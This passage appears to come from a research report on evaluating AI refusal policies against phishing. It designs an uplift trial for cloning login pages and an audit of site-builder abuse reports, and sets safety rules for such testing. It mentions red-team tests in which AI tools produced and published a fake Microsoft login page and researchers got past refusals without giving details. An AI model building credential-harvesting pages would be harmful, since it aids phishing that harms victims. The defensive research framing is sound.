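Everyone gets the same task, which is to copy the login page of an invented company, on a closed network, so that it records a dummy login. Software checks whether each page works, and raters who don't know the groups score its likeness to the original. The share of success that the policy prevents is:

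*u = (S₃ − S₂) / S₃*

*S₂* and *S₃* are the success rates of the second and third groups. If 80% succeed with the helpful model and 76% with the one that may refuse, *u* is 5%. The control group shows the most that any refusal policy could achieve. If 60% of that group succeed, a policy would prevent only a quarter of the successes seen with the helpful model, even if every model refused perfectly.

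Detecting a fall from 80% to 76% in the share of people who finish, which is the *u* of 5% assumed earlier, would take about 1,700 people in each group. With 55 people a group, a trial could reliably detect a fall from 80% to 55%, which is a *u* of 31%. An affordable trial can therefore show whether refusals prevent a lot, but it can't confirm the 5%. Measuring how long people take would reveal smaller effects, because refusals could slow people down even if nearly everyone eventually finishes.

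Several things could bias the result:

- Volunteers aren't phishers. A criminal may be more persistent, or may already know where to get a kit.
- The control group has no kits, so the trial would make models look more useful than they are. Researchers could add a group that receives a ready-made page for the invented company, as a harmless stand-in for one.
- People in the control group may use AI anyway, and many search engines now write AI answers. The researchers would have to supply the computers and block both.
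- The model may change during the trial. Only one of the nine models that Jordan tested was a fixed version.

Even a perfect trial covers only the phishing page. If refusals stop mostly the less harmful phishers, the share of working pages prevented will overstate *u*.

### Auditing a site builder

A site builder that tightens its rules can measure the effect on real phishing. The simplest audit compares abuse reports before and after the change, but the raw count is misleading when the platform is growing. If reports fall from 400 a month to 300 while the number of new sites rises from 50,000 to 60,000, reports per 10,000 new sites fall from 80 to 50, or by 37.5%.

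Some of that fall might have happened without the policy. If a similar builder that changed nothing saw its rate fall by 20% over the same months, the first builder could have expected about 64 reports per 10,000 sites. The policy then accounts for a fall from 64 to 50, or about 22%. This comparison works only if the two builders would otherwise have followed the same trend. They might not have if, for example, a phishing service with many customers on one of them was taken down.

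Other confounders are harder to remove:

- **Reporting.** A security company that starts watching the platform will raise the count, and phishers who hide their pages better will lower it. The builder can avoid both by having people inspect a random sample of new sites every month.
- **Timing.** Companies tend to tighten their rules after a bad month, and the next month is usually better whatever they do. The audit should use at least a year of earlier data.
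- **Displacement.** Phishers may move to another host, so the builder's figures improve while the number of victims stays the same. Auditors should look for pages with the same design or brand elsewhere.

Applying the policy to a random half of new accounts would deal with timing and much of the reporting problem. Phishers could open new accounts until one worked, which would make the policy look weaker than it is. The builder should also count appeals and abandoned projects in both halves, because they are its best evidence about honest users. Lovable had the data for this kind of audit when it added its checks in July 2025.

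### Safeguards for the research

These tests produce phishing pages, so researchers need rules to keep the pages from causing harm. They should use invented brands unless the research question requires a real one and its owner agrees. They should enter only dummy logins and keep the pages on machines with no internet connection. Researchers should delete working copies of real pages once they have graded them.

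Site builders make the last rules hard to follow because they publish pages automatically. In Guardio Labs' test, Lovable published the fake Microsoft page at a public address containing a misspelling of the company's name. A tester should first get a private copy of the service from the builder. Some model makers also forbid unsolicited safety testing, so getting permission protects the researchers as well as the public.

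An ethics board should review any study with human participants, as one did for the raters in Ji and colleagues' study. Researchers running an uplift trial should tell participants beforehand that they will be making an imitation login page, and should not let them take home the tutorials or finished pages.

Other researchers can't repeat a test without its prompts, but publishing prompts that got past a safeguard helps phishers until the company fixes the safeguard. Malloy and Bissyande withheld the full details of how they avoided refusals but released the code of 200 generated websites. Jordan plans to release the requests, the verdict on each trial and the analysis code, but not the models' replies to the harmful prompts. Researchers testing login pages could publish the honest request in each pair, the grading rules and the result for every request. They could share the malicious requests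 and the working pages with vetted researchers who ask for them, after the model makers have had time to act on the results.
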